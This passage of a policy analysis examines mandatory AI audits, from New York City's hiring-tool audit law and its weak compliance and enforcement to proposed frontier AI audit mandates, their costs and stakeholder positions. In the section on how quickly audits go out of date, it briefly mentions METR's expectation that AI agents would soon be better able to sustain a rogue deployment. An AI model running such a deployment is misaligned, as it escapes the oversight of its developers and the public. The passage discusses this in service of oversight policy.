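A legal mandate can also fail to produce useful audits. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for racial and sex bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use the tool.

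Audits under Local Law 144 compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's rate is 0.8 of the men's. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination, but the law doesn't require a tool to reach any particular ratio.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for these documents on employers' websites about five months after the law took effect. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues analyzed every audit they could find up to early November 2024. The New York State Comptroller then examined the city's enforcement, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings.

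| Source | What the researchers or auditors examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Null Compliance* | 391 employers | 18 had posted an audit (5%) and 13 had posted a notice (3%) |
| Gerchick and colleagues | All the audits they could find | 116 audits, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies |
| State Comptroller | 32 companies' audits that the city had already reviewed | The city had found 1 problem; the Comptroller found at least 17 potential ones |

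The other 95% of employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not use automated tools, and employers have wide discretion to decide whether a tool is covered. If a manager says she gives other factors at least as much weight as the tool's score, and never lets the score override them, the company may not need an audit. Outsiders can't check such a claim, so they can't tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law.

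Incomplete audits can also give the public false assurance. In *Null Compliance*, 96% of the ratios in the published audits were above 0.8. The tools may be fair, but employers with bad results may also have chosen not to publish them. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for applicants whose race or sex the audits didn't record, they found that many tools could have fallen below 0.8. Yet early news coverage described the law as requiring companies to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist".

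Enforcement depended on complaints, but applicants often can't know that an employer used a tool. People who complained might not have reached the right office, because the city's hotline misrouted 75% of the Comptroller's test calls. The city has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

Frontier AI laws avoid some of these problems. A company can't escape an audit by claiming that it gives little weight to its model, because the thresholds depend on computing, revenue and spending. Officials would also notice a missing report, because there are so few developers.

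But Illinois shares other weaknesses with New York City. Its audits don't have to judge whether a company's framework is good enough, and its officials may struggle to recognize a poor audit. Bullock notes that the law doesn't explicitly empower any state agency to define the auditing standards it refers to. New York City's reviewers missed most of the potential problems in audits that were largely short tables of selection rates, and an audit of a frontier developer would be much harder to check.

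### Whether the benefits exceed the costs

No study has measured how much harm audits of frontier developers would prevent, but a rough calculation can show how effective they would need to be to justify their cost. If audits of five developers cost $55 million a year in total, they would pay for themselves by reducing the annual chance of a $1 billion disaster by 5.5 percentage points, or of a $100 billion disaster by about 0.06 points. The first reduction seems a lot to expect of an audit, but the second is plausible. The case for a mandate is therefore strongest for companies whose models could cause the largest disasters.

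That calculation leaves out the difficulty of deciding what an auditor should accept. Two competent reviewers applying the FRONTIER Act's test of "acceptable levels" could agree on the facts and still reach opposite conclusions. King considers the bill's lack of fixed technical standards a strength, because today's standards may not suit future models. The bill's critics want the government to decide how much risk is acceptable. Congress could address both concerns by setting the acceptable level of risk and letting experts choose how to measure it. Even without that standard, auditors can answer many factual questions, including whether a company ran the tests it promised.

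The shortage of auditors is a more immediate problem. If eight developers each needed 15 specialists for half of every year, the work would occupy 60 people full-time. That is a small number, but few people have the necessary experience. King expects the FRONTIER Act to attract former AI company engineers and insurance specialists into auditing. *Null Compliance* offers some support for this, having found that New York City's law created a market for auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors by specialty and letting several firms share an audit. Starting a mandate before enough qualified auditors are available will encourage superficial work, but waiting for them could delay it indefinitely unless the mandate has a final start date.

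Companies also have good reason to worry that audits could expose their secrets. A stolen copy of a model's weights could be worth billions of dollars, and every outsider with access adds some risk. But auditors seldom need a copy. They can test a model on the company's own computers and read sensitive documents on its premises, as METR did at OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already share confidential information with financial auditors and potential buyers. A harder problem is that a company can use the same secrecy rules to hide an embarrassing finding. The FRONTIER Act would limit this for the largest developers, because an official would see the unredacted assessment.

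Audits could favor established companies, because a large developer can absorb the expense more easily than a new competitor. METR's investigation involved $400,000 of model use. Ten like it would equal about 1.2% of the roughly $333 million that a company at the spending threshold for the FRONTIER Act's middle tier spends on AI development each year. Staff time would add to the cost, and a delayed release could cost far more. The bill's exemption for smaller developers is therefore sensible.

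King, however, identifies a gap in the top tier. The bill would require the most demanding review only for companies that meet both a spending test and a revenue test, so a developer could spend well over $10 billion and still be exempt because it had no revenue. King would apply that review to companies that meet either test.

Finally, an audit can become outdated quickly. After its review in February and March, METR expected that within months AI agents would be substantially better able to sustain a rogue deployment. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, and its website lists a second one from August to October. This is a good objection to auditing only once a year, as in Illinois, but not to auditing in general. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors state the conditions under which each conclusion stops being valid. Matters that change slowly, such as who can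 block a release, could wait for a yearly review, while a major new model or a serious incident would trigger an extra one.

### Where companies, campaigners and officials stand

OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's audit requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told lawmakers about the company's position at a roundtable in Washington. It was the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for third-party assessments. A single federal requirement could suit a large company that faces several state laws, but OpenAI would also have to submit to the audits.

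Anthropic is promoting its own draft bill. A company spokesperson told Bloomberg that it would require developers to test their models, publish the findings, and let independent evaluators review models routinely (*Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*). The government could also block dangerous releases, so an auditor's warning could lead officials to stop a product.

AVERI supports mandatory audits for all frontier AI developers, including the smaller ones that the FRONTIER Act would exempt, according to the Associated Press. AVERI's Nat Purser argues that models are becoming harder to oversee as they become more powerful. Fathom supports the bill's use of licensed private verifiers but wants stronger government enforcement. Both organizations exist partly to promote independent audits or verification.

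Other campaigners think auditing is not enough. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, called for audits that are "both mandatory and conducted independently". Their main demand was for the government, instead of AI companies, to set binding safety standards. That demand is a strong criticism of audits that check only whether a company follows its own framework. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, has gone further by proposing a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence.

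President Trump, who favors "self-policing", has resisted anything that could hinder the AI industry because he considers it vital to global competition and the American stock market, according to the Associated Press. But according to Bullock, an executive order called for a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency, to test models' hacking abilities before release, and his administration's senior officials even considered mandatory licensing.

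Opponents of a mandate can fairly argue that voluntary audits could start sooner and that companies can change the terms as methods improve. Their argument about competition is weaker because it applies to a rule that makes companies wait for approval before releasing a model. A yearly check of whether a developer kept its promises would hardly slow the developer down.

### Compliance-only, risk-based and phased mandates

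Legislators can require auditors to check only whether a company follows its own framework, or also to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They can start with the first requirement and add the second later.

| Ground for comparison | Compliance-only | Risk-based | Phased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest example | Illinois | The FRONTIER Act's review of very large developers | None of the laws or bills compared here |
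| What the auditor needs | Records, staff and a clear framework | The same, plus new tests and a standard for acceptable risk | Records and staff at first, the rest later |
| A company with a vague framework | Passes easily | Can fail | Passes at first but can fail later |
| Main danger | The public mistakes compliance for safety | Auditors have to make judgments that nobody has agreed how to make | Legislators postpone the later stages |

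A compliance-only mandate is the easiest to introduce, but it would do little about a company like xAI, whose framework contains few specific promises. Assessing risk is more important than checking compliance, but if a risk-based mandate started tomorrow, a small number of auditors would have to do the work without an agreed standard.

A phased mandate seems best. In the first year, auditors would check compliance, confirm that they had received the access they needed, and test whether the company had reported its incidents. In the second year, they would also assess the company's safeguards against biological weapons and cyberattacks, but a poor result would carry no penalty. By the fourth year, the government would have set a standard for acceptable risk, and companies that failed to meet it would have to fix the problem.

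Officials would also learn from the early audits. Bullock argues that the federal government should start building expertise now because it can't build it in days or months once a crisis begins. He also warns that the June draft left it unclear what would happen if an auditor found a company's safeguards inadequate. A phased law should settle that from the start and fix the date of each stage, because companies will have strong reason to lobby against the later stages.
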